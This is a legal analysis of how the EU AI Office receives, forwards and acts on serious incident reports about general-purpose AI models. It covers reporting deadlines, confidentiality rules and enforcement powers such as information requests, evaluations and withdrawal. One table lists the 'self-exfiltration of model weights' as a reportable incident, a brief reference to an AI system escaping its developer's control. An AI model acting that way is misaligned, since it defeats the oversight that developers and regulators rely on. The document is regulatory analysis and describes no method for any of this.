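# What happens to serious incident reports after they reach the EU AI Office

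## What a serious incident report is and who must receive it

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in every member state. Most of it concerns products that contain AI, but one chapter covers the large models those products are built on. That chapter requires the companies behind the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Whether a report also goes to anyone in the member states depends on the phrase "as appropriate", which the Act does not define.

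### The companies and the authorities

The duty to report falls on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duty covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many tasks and whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate a model. Under the recitals of the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, a provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The AI Office should therefore know in advance which companies might send it an incident report.

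The AI Office supervises these models. It has no legal personality of its own, so in law its acts are the Commission's.

Article 3(48) limits the term "national competent authority" to a member state's market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems and can restrict, withdraw or recall them. Notifying authorities appoint and oversee the bodies that test AI systems before sale, and would have little use for an incident report.

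ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, supports the member states and the EU institutions. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) are national teams that receive cyber incident reports and help the victims. Neither a CSIRT nor a police force is automatically a national competent authority under the AI Act. Reports reach ENISA and the CSIRTs under separate cybersecurity laws.

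### Who owes the report, and to whom

Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report this information "to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities".

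All three duties fall on the provider. The AI Office and the national authorities appear only as recipients, and the sentence does not oblige the AI Office to forward what it receives. If a market surveillance authority in Madrid has not heard about an incident it ought to know about, Article 55 gives it grounds for complaint against the provider but not against the AI Office.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to require the AI Office to pass on information from some serious incident reports. The new Article 75(1a) covers high-risk AI systems (systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or medical devices) that the AI Office itself supervises. Their providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must then "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the market surveillance authority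 of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. The legislators left Article 55 unchanged, perhaps deliberately or perhaps because nobody thought of it, so the AI Office has no such duty for reports about models.

Under Recital 115, the provider should report to the Commission and national competent authorities, without the qualifier "as appropriate" that appears in Article 55. A recital is one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty of its own. The law firm Latham & Watkins also omits the qualifier when it summarises Article 55. On that reading, national authorities would always get a copy. But the article is the binding text, and a reading that gives "as appropriate" no effect is hard to defend.

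It is unclear what the two words do mean. They could let the provider choose which of 27 countries' authorities to tell, or decide whether to tell any of them at all. The Act sets no test for either choice, such as the place of the harm, the number of victims or the country where the provider has its office. A provider that tells only the AI Office therefore seems to have a respectable argument that it has complied. The Act also gives no help to a provider that wants to tell a national authority but doesn't know which one.

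### What counts as a serious incident

The definition is in Article 3(49). It covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" with one of these harms as its direct or indirect result:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
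- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the list much broader. If a criminal uses a model to write attack code and then shuts down a power station with it, the second item arguably applies to the model's provider.

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but Article 55 applies the term to models without adjusting it. The Act distinguishes models from systems. According to recital 97 in the Council of the European Union text, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. A recital in European Union (2024) that restates the harms also ties them to incidents "resulting from the use of their AI systems".

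This matters little for most incidents, because a model that hurts someone has usually done so as part of a chatbot, an agent or some other product that counts as a system. The difficulty arises when the model is not part of a product. For example, if a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the provider's storage, it is hard to identify an AI system that has malfunctioned, and nobody has yet suffered any of the listed harms.

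*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter does not define "serious incident" separately. Under the glossary, any term defined in Article 3 of the Act keeps the Act's meaning, which prevails over competing readings, so the Code's definition has the same mismatch as the Act's. But the Code changes the causal test. Its deadlines depend on whether "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" a listed outcome, so a provider can apply them without first deciding where the model ends and the system begins.

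Commission guidance has not settled the point either. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers Article 73, a separate regime under which providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft expressly excludes the reports that model providers must make under Article 55.

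### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 of the Code turns the one sentence in Article 55 into a procedure, which starts with detecting incidents. A signatory considers the Code's methods for monitoring a model after release and reviews outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must also make it easier for users and for companies that build on its model to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels for reporting to itself, the AI Office or national authorities.

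The report has nine items. Seven belong in the first report: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's part in the incident, the provider's response, and any actions the provider recommends to the authorities. The other two can follow later: a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, and any patterns from monitoring that seem connected, including data on near misses. Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not require a report.

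Providers give this information to the best of their knowledge and must note in the report anything they do not yet know. They may redact what other EU law forbids them to disclose. Under one recital of the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Among the harms in Article 3(49)? |
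|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health (mental or physical), infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |

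For signatories, the better reading of the second row seems to be that a cybersecurity breach is a serious incident even if it causes no further harm. The Code lists the theft of weights by name, which would be pointless if theft alone never counted, and another of its recitals calls for a reading that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. However, a cybersecurity breach is not one of the harms in the Act, and under the glossary the Act's definition takes precedence. Someone could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only when the breach also causes one of those harms, such as damaging property or disrupting a hospital. The first reading is much less secure for a company that has not signed the Code and answers only to the Act.

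All four deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so an incident can be weeks old before the first report is late. Reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code also makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which it does not explain.

In the stolen weights example, the thief copies the weights on 1 March and the provider finds out on 20 March. The first report is due by 25 March. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 22 April. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where it can, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If the provider adopts these measures on 1 June, the final report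 is due by 31 July. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

Each of these reports goes to the AI Office "and, as applicable, to national competent authorities". The Act's wording is "as appropriate". The change may be a drafting accident, but "as applicable" seems to refer to another rule that determines when national authorities must receive a report, and the Code contains no such rule. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate", roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but the Code does not use that word here, and a voluntary code could not fix the meaning of a statute anyway.

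### The reporting template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow the information in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expected the form to make reporting more consistent and transparent.

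None of the nine items in Commitment 9 covers which other authorities the provider has told. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor act legal mentions a field for this in the template, and if the template simply follows the Commitment, it has none. This inference relies on descriptions of the template and could be wrong. act legal does note that the template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which one would expect it to have.

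Without such a field, an official at the AI Office who opens a report about a cyberattack could not tell from the form whether a CSIRT already has the technical details or whether any national authority knows, and would have to ask. A provider can volunteer this information under its response to the incident and use the item on recommendations to suggest whom the AI Office should warn.

### Providers outside the Code, and the dates

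A provider that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents, because Article 55 itself requires it. The article asks for "relevant information" "without undue delay", while the Code lists nine items and sets deadlines in days. A provider outside the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission may well cite the Code's deadlines as a measure of undue delay.

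Samwald and colleagues state that adhering to the code of practice is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. According to recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory could meet every deadline and still breach the Act, for instance by withholding information from a national authority when it was "appropriate" to share it.

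The duty's start date depends on when a model reached the EU market. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) places Chapter V, which contains Article 55, in the second group of provisions, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Models released on the EU market on or after that date are covered from their release. For models already on the market, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed much of the Act's regime for high-risk systems but did not change these dates. The Commission's powers to enforce the duty began on 2 August 2026. Research and testing before a model's release can be entirely exempt from these rules, which matters a great deal for the incidents of 2026.

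### Two kinds of power to intervene

A report can help stop harm only if someone acts on it. Whoever acts needs a power to intervene, which means legal authority and the staff and technical means to use it. This power can take two forms.

An authority with power to bind the provider can order it to change a model, restrict access to it or take it off the market, and can penalise a refusal. This power works only while the provider still controls the model. A separate power is to act on the affected systems, meaning the computers, networks or services where the harm is happening. Whoever holds it can disconnect a compromised server, block traffic or restore a hospital's records from a backup without the provider's cooperation.

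After the weights are stolen, an order to the provider might secure its remaining storage and make it hand over technical details, but it would not recover the stolen copy. If the thief then used the model to attack a water utility, the useful power would be authority over the utility's network. An authority with neither power can still pass the report, or a warning based on it, to one that has the power needed. This is called onward routing, and it helps only if the warning reaches someone with the right power in time.

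## What the AI Office does with a report and when it may pass it on

The AI Act covers the sending of serious incident reports in some detail but has almost no rules on how to handle them. It sets no deadline for the AI Office to read a report about a model, answer the provider or warn anyone else. The Office is fairly free to share what it learns, and the Act's confidentiality rules are much less restrictive than they first appear.

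### How a report arrives

The Commission's reporting form serves mainly to document compliance and secondarily to alert the AI Office to incidents. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a way for providers to show that they meet Article 55(1)(c).

It is unclear where the completed form goes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began, lists three channels: a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on someone else's model). It does not describe a channel for providers' own incident reports.

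A large provider probably sends its report to officials it already knows. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) summarises a Commission FAQ on general-purpose models, which says that "technical compliance dialogues" with providers have been the Office's main tool since 2025. The Office expects to hold more of them after August 2026 and to use formal powers where they fail. Its first response to an incident report is therefore most likely to be a conversation with the company, without any national authority taking part.

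The three public channels matter more when a provider reports nothing. A downstream provider can complain that its model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties covered. The downstream provider has to give its name, explain why it qualifies and email a reasoned case. An engineer at the model provider can use the whistleblower tool anonymously and answer the Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

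The public complaint tool excludes the duties of model providers, but it is the tool with a described forwarding step, in which the Office can send a complaint about an AI system to a national market surveillance authority.

### Who reads it

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That figure excludes the rest of the Office and does not show how many of the 36 would handle an incident report. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the Office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

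In July the legislators added a promise of "adequate resources" to Article 64, but the promise is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not by itself fund any posts. According to a recital in the EU's Digital Omnibus, the Office should have enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise.

The Office can also draw on outside scientists. The European Commission reported in August that the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, had recently met for the first time, and that Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford had become the Office's lead scientific adviser. These advisers can help establish what a model did, but they do not provide a round-the-clock response to incidents.

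Neither the Commission's August announcement nor The Next Web mentions a duty officer, an emergency number or a weekend rota. If a signatory learns on a Friday evening that its model helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, the Code gives it two days, until Sunday evening, to report. Without weekend cover, a report sent that evening could go unread until Monday.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Allowing for leave, that requires five to six full-time people, about a sixth of a unit of 36. An on-call rota would take far less staff time, and the Office may well have one that it has never publicized.

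Once the Office has read a report, someone must judge whether the model played the part the provider describes. The Next Web reported that the Office and its external evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August. Without access, the Office depends heavily on the provider's own account.

### No deadline for the AI Office

Article 55 places duties on the provider alone. Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement of the rules on models, give the Commission powers but no timetable for dealing with an incident report. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to handle people's affairs within a reasonable time, but a victim would struggle to derive a specific deadline from that duty.

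The missing deadline looks less like an oversight of EU law in general once one sets it beside the deadlines for AI systems:

| What arrives | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident report about a model (Article 55) | AI Office | No deadline to assess, answer or forward |
| Serious incident report about a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises (Article 75(1a)) | AI Office | Send the relevant information "promptly" to one national authority |
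| Serious incident report about any other high-risk system (Article 73) | Market surveillance authority | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
| National authority's request for action on a system that the AI Office supervises (Article 75(2a)) | AI Office | Say within four months whether it will act |
| National authority's request for information about a model, for an investigation of a high-risk system (Article 75(3)) | AI Office | Supply what it considers relevant within 30 days |

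Article 73, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, also requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents immediately. Most of the article applies, with the necessary changes, to the Office's own high-risk cases, so the seven-day deadline seems to apply to the Office there. The Office could therefore have a deadline for a report about a recruitment tool but not for one about the frontier model underneath it.

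An incident can fall under both regimes. The European Commission explains in its general FAQ on the Act that an AI agent (a system that takes actions in its environment) typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. If the same company supplies the model and the agent, and the agent counts as high-risk, the Office would have to pass on the system report. But most agents are probably not high-risk, and the classification rules for the relevant systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, there seem to be no reports to which the duty to transmit or the 30-day rule could apply.

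Published procedures could fill the gap. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists procedural rules for general-purpose models among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The FAQ on general-purpose models covers serious incident reporting, but the Future of Life Institute's summary of it does not mention forwarding reports.

An earlier document, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office. The chairs introduced the appendix as dealing with the review and adaptation of the Code, which is separate from deciding whom to contact after an attack. The Commission's August announcement doesn't describe a triage procedure or criteria for warning a member state, and an outsider cannot tell from it whether the Office has written any.

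### The legal grounds for telling someone else

No rule specifically requires the Office to forward a model report, so its authority to do so has to come from several more general provisions. These differ in whom the Office may tell and whether it has a choice.

Article 78(4) is the most useful. Under it, the Act's confidentiality rules do not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission, the member states and "their relevant authorities" with regard to "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings" (text as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*). This saving clause stops the confidentiality rules from limiting rights that the Commission already has, but it creates no new rights and no duty to warn anyone.

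The phrase "relevant authorities" looks wider than the Act's defined term "national competent authorities", and could plausibly include a CSIRT or a police cybercrime unit. This wider reading seems better because the same paragraph also preserves duties to give information under national criminal law. However, "relevant" could mean relevant to the AI Act, which would limit the phrase to the market surveillance authorities. ENISA is not in the list because it is neither the Commission nor a member state's authority, but the clause preserves the Commission's rights without limiting whom the Commission may talk to.

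Article 64, headed "AI Office", gives little guidance on when the Office may pass on a report. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, the article has three paragraphs. The Commission must develop EU expertise through the Office, the member states must facilitate the Office's tasks, and the Office must get adequate resources. The duty to help falls on the member states, not on the Office. At most, one can argue that an office whose function includes monitoring and supervising models must be able to warn people about them. That would allow the Office to issue a warning but not require it to, and Article 64 doesn't specify who would receive one.

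Under Articles 65 and 66, the Office could raise an incident at the European Artificial Intelligence Board or in the Board's standing group for market surveillance authorities. The Board has one representative per member state, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as an observer. The Office attends Board meetings without a vote, provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board can invite other national and EU bodies case by case, so ENISA could attend a discussion of a cyberattack.

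None of this obliges the Office to bring a report to the Board. Article 66 lists what the Board "may in particular" do, including helping to coordinate national authorities and cooperating with EU bodies on cybersecurity. Its reference to serious incident reports, in connection with reviewing the Act, is to reports under Article 73, not Article 55. ENISA also has a permanent seat on the advisory forum, a separate body of industry, researchers and civil society. The forum is a poor place to discuss a live attack because it includes companies and has to meet only twice a year.

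The duty of sincere cooperation is the only one of these grounds that obliges the Commission to act. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU and the member states to help each other carry out tasks that arise from the treaties. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Court of Justice relied on this duty to order the Commission to give documents to a Dutch judge investigating suspected fraud over fishing quotas, unless the Commission could show compelling reasons to refuse.

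That judge knew there was information to ask for. A market surveillance authority or CSIRT that makes a specific request after an incident has a decent claim to an answer, but it has to know about the incident first. The Court might one day hold that the Commission must volunteer a warning when it knows of a serious danger to a member state, but it would be unwise to plan an emergency response around that. The duty of sincere cooperation also sets no deadline. The Commission owes it to the member states, including their cyber teams, police and courts.

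Article 75(3) has the same weakness. It obliges the Office to give information about a model only to a market surveillance authority that is investigating a high-risk system and has failed to get the information elsewhere.

The Office may warn almost any public authority in the EU, but it does not have to warn any of them unless asked. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, sets rules for forwarding the reports it covers. The AI Act's legislators added a similar rule in July 2026, which requires the Office to share information from certain monitoring by outside experts with the relevant national authorities, again only for AI systems under its supervision.

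The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, but this does not seem to justify the difference, because national authorities also have a use for reports about models. They supervise many of the products that other companies build on these models, and they can act on those products only if they know that the model has a problem.

### Whether confidentiality blocks forwarding

An official who would rather keep a report within the AI Office can cite Article 78.

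Article 55(3) makes information that the Office obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets, subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Article 78(1) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work. The interests it protects include trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information.

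The protection is meant to support what the European Commission's *Recital 167* calls "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. Authorities can share information more safely if the recipient can keep it confidential. National competent authorities must also observe Article 78, so the same rule still protects the information when the Office sends a report to a market surveillance authority. It is more doubtful whether a CSIRT is "involved in the application" of the Act, so the Office might want a confidentiality undertaking before sending a CSIRT anything commercially sensitive.

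Article 78 also requires authorities to protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. Under a stricter rule in SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, only market surveillance staff with the appropriate security clearance may see the technical documents of high-risk systems whose providers are police, immigration or asylum authorities. This rule would not normally affect a model provider's incident report.

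Article 78(4) protects exchanges of information and warnings from these restrictions. Article 78 therefore does not forbid forwarding a report, at least to another public authority that needs the information.

Article 78(4) lifts only the restrictions in Article 78 itself, so other limits on sharing still apply. EU officials owe a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which specifically covers information about companies. Data protection law applies to victims' names and medical details, and to any personal data in the prompts that led to the incident. These rules are a good reason to edit a report before sending it, but they rarely justify sending nothing, because a useful warning seldom needs the victim's name or the provider's source code.

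The Act also does not require the provider's consent. Under recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus, authorities do need a company's consent to reuse information between enforcement of the AI Act and of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Legislators also restricted the use of information that the Office gathers with its new powers over AI systems to the purposes of the AI Act. Neither limit applies to model reports under Article 55.

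The earlier example of stolen weights shows how the Office might edit a report. The provider's first report might name its storage supplier, describe the flaw that the thief used and explain the company's internal access controls. A CSIRT needs to know about the flaw because other organisations may have the same one, but sending those details to every authority in 27 countries could help another thief. A market surveillance authority doesn't need to know about the flaw or the access controls, only which model was stolen and what it can do. The Office can draft a separate warning for each of them, since Article 78 does not limit it to sending the whole form or nothing.

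The test is stricter for recipients outside the EU. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may, but need not, exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

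The word "regulatory" could exclude some of the most useful recipients. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but does not regulate them. The AI Office could avoid this problem by removing confidential details from a warning, because Article 78(5) restricts only confidential information. Since most of these providers are American, the company can often tell its own government without waiting for the AI Office.

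### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The Act has one route for bringing a danger from a particular model before all the member states. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

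The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the Board. Under Article 66, the Board can give the Commission an opinion on the alert and receive opinions from the member states.

An incident report can lead to such an alert, but Article 90 does not make the report itself an alert, and the Act does not require the Office to show reports to the panel. The Office could choose to do so when it asks the panel for advice. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 68 requires the experts to keep what they see confidential and forbids them to take instructions from anyone, so the Office could not order an alert. If the experts issued an alert based on a report, the Office would already know about the incident, but the Commission would have to inform the Board before acting on the alert.

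Alerts may be more valuable for incidents that no provider has reported. The panel's sixty specialists read the research and test models for a living, so they could notice a danger before the company admits to it. It is hard to judge how quickly they could act together, because the panel had only just met by August 2026.

Speed is a problem at the Board as well. The Office convenes the Board at the request of the chair, who is one of the national representatives. Articles 65 and 66 contain no emergency procedure, though the Board's own rules might. The representatives are responsible for coordinating their countries' competent authorities, not the CSIRTs, so a representative who learns of an attack at a Board meeting still has to find the right cyber team at home.

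## What the AI Office can order a provider to do

The AI Office has more direct powers over the provider that sent the report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, take the model off the EU market and fine a provider that refuses to comply. *Article 88* requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office. In theory, the Commission could restrict a model on the day it reads a report, but nobody has tested the legal basis for acting that fast.

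### Information requests

Article 91 has the lowest threshold, as the Commission does not have to suspect a breach to use it. The Commission may ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. After an incident, the Office could use this power to request details missing from the first report, such as the root cause, which the provider may not report until weeks later.

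Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The Act sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a separate set of rules on proceedings adopted in July 2026, requires the Commission to consider the provider's right to be heard and the need for speed. It also allows extensions on a reasoned request.

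The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or measures. The dialogue has no set timetable, so it could consist of a phone call on the day the report arrives or continue for months.

Article 101(1) caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is the same for breaches of the Act, bad or missing answers, denial of access to a model and failure to carry out a requested measure. Mondaq correctly reports this cap. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or denying access to a model. That lower figure seems to come from Article 99(5), which deals with misleading information about AI systems.

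### Evaluations and access to the model

If a provider's answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance, the Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. That wording suggests that an incident report is enough to justify an evaluation without an alert or an earlier information request. The Office must consult the Board first, so the member states' representatives would learn that something was wrong. The Board has no deadline to reply and cannot veto the evaluation.

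When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means and the time limit. Under its rules on proceedings, the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. The Office will probably need these powers, because it had trouble getting access to some frontier models earlier in 2026.

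The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators, which should save time. It finds other outside experts through a public call or a procurement procedure and must consider any contracts the experts have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rules set no time limit for the evaluation itself. A provider that denies access can be fined up to the same 3% ceiling.

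Even with access, the AI Office will have to choose how to score a model's tests, and some of what it can order next depends on the result. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted a refusal to carry out a dangerous task as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This choice is cautious and defensible, but an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would give the same model a lower danger score.

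### Requests for measures

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

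Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply with a request for measures. A recital in European Union (2024) also describes providers' duties as "enforceable" through such requests. The Act's newer rules for AI systems distinguish a simple request for information, which a company may decline, from a formal decision, which it must follow, but the rules for models do not. A careful Commission would therefore issue a request for measures as a formal decision, which binds the provider under the EU treaties and which the provider can challenge in court.

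The Commission's only sanction is a fine. It cannot switch off a provider's servers or charge a penalty for each day the provider disobeys. The rules on proceedings mention "periodic penalty payments" when they set limitation periods, but Article 101 provides only for fines.

The power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It does not cover Article 55, which deals with incident reporting and cybersecurity, so the Commission apparently cannot use it to order a company to file a missing incident report or secure its model weights. The Commission can still fine the company for the breach and demand the missing facts under Article 91. Christoph summarises the power as making a provider "comply with its obligations", which is broader than the text.

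Mitigation also seems to have a stricter condition than withdrawal, though it is the milder measure. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can order a fix, such as a better filter against requests for attack code, but apparently not before it removes the model from the market. Only the clause on mitigation mentions an evaluation. The recital similarly links mitigation to "identified systemic risks" but mentions restriction, withdrawal and recall without any condition.

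The literal reading seems right that a withdrawal does not require an Article 92 evaluation, though the Commission still needs solid evidence for one. A provider would object that withdrawal, as the harshest measure, cannot have the lightest test. Christoph calls it a step for "the most extreme case", and Mondaq reserves it for serious cases. The article does not require the Commission to try milder measures first, but it does require the measure to be "necessary and appropriate", and EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate. A court would want to know why a filter would not have been enough, and a Commission that had never evaluated the model might struggle to answer.

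A restriction can also be milder than a withdrawal. The Commission could arguably request that a provider offer the model only to vetted customers until an evaluation is complete, though the provider might object that this is actually a mitigation measure. The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" are also hard to apply to models, because Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines them only for AI systems. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, recall would presumably mean cutting off EU customers who already have access.

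The Commission can get a binding fix faster if the provider cooperates. During the structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate a risk at EU level. The Commission can make these binding by decision, without first carrying out an evaluation, and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. The danger is that officials in a hurry could accept a fix that nobody outside the company has tested.

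### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations, which may not exceed 50 pages. The provider can also see the Commission's file, with protection for other companies' secrets.

The European Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Each investigative step, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court. For a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the 3% ceiling above €9 billion. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million. These fines may deter a company from ignoring an order, but they come too late to stop an attack.

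### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Before an authority takes a measure against a company, it must give the company an appropriate period of at least 10 working days to respond. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the measure and explain how the company can challenge it.

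The authority may skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The case for skipping the hearing would be strong during an attack on hospitals, but weak if the provider had contained the incident a week earlier.

### Interim measures and the Digital Services Act

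An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority makes before it has finished investigating. The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, but the Commission included them in Article 5(3) of its rules on proceedings. These measures can keep a model off the market. The Commission may order them before it opens proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely on a first look at the evidence.

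The technology industry association CCIA Europe objected to the draft in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that EU law allows such measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements. It also complained that the draft gave providers no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power in the final text.

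CCIA Europe has a serious point about the limits of an implementing regulation. Articles 92 and 101 let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a market ban goes well beyond that. The Commission's best reply is that it already had the power, since Article 93 lets it restrict a model and Article 18 lets it skip the hearing in an emergency. But if so, Article 5(3) adds little, and the Commission would be safer relying on Article 93. The complaint about the hearing is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act applies whether or not the implementing rules repeat it.

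Article 70 of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power over very large online platforms and search engines, on much firmer ground:

| | Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Rules on AI models, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | The act of Parliament and Council | The Commission's implementing regulation |
| Timing | During proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance | Before proceedings for a fine |
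| Urgent risk | Serious damage to users of the service | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests |
| Evidence | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement |
| Duration | A specified period, renewable | No rule |
| Penalty for ignoring the order | Up to 6% of turnover, plus daily penalties | None stated |

The lack of an explicit penalty for ignoring interim measures could matter most. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures. A provider could argue that it can ignore an interim measure without penalty, so the Commission would do well to cite both articles in a single order.

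The threat of an order backed by a penalty can be enough to make a company act. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to use Article 70 of the Digital Services Act to suspend a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the programme itself before the Commission issued an order.

### The shortest path from a report to a restriction

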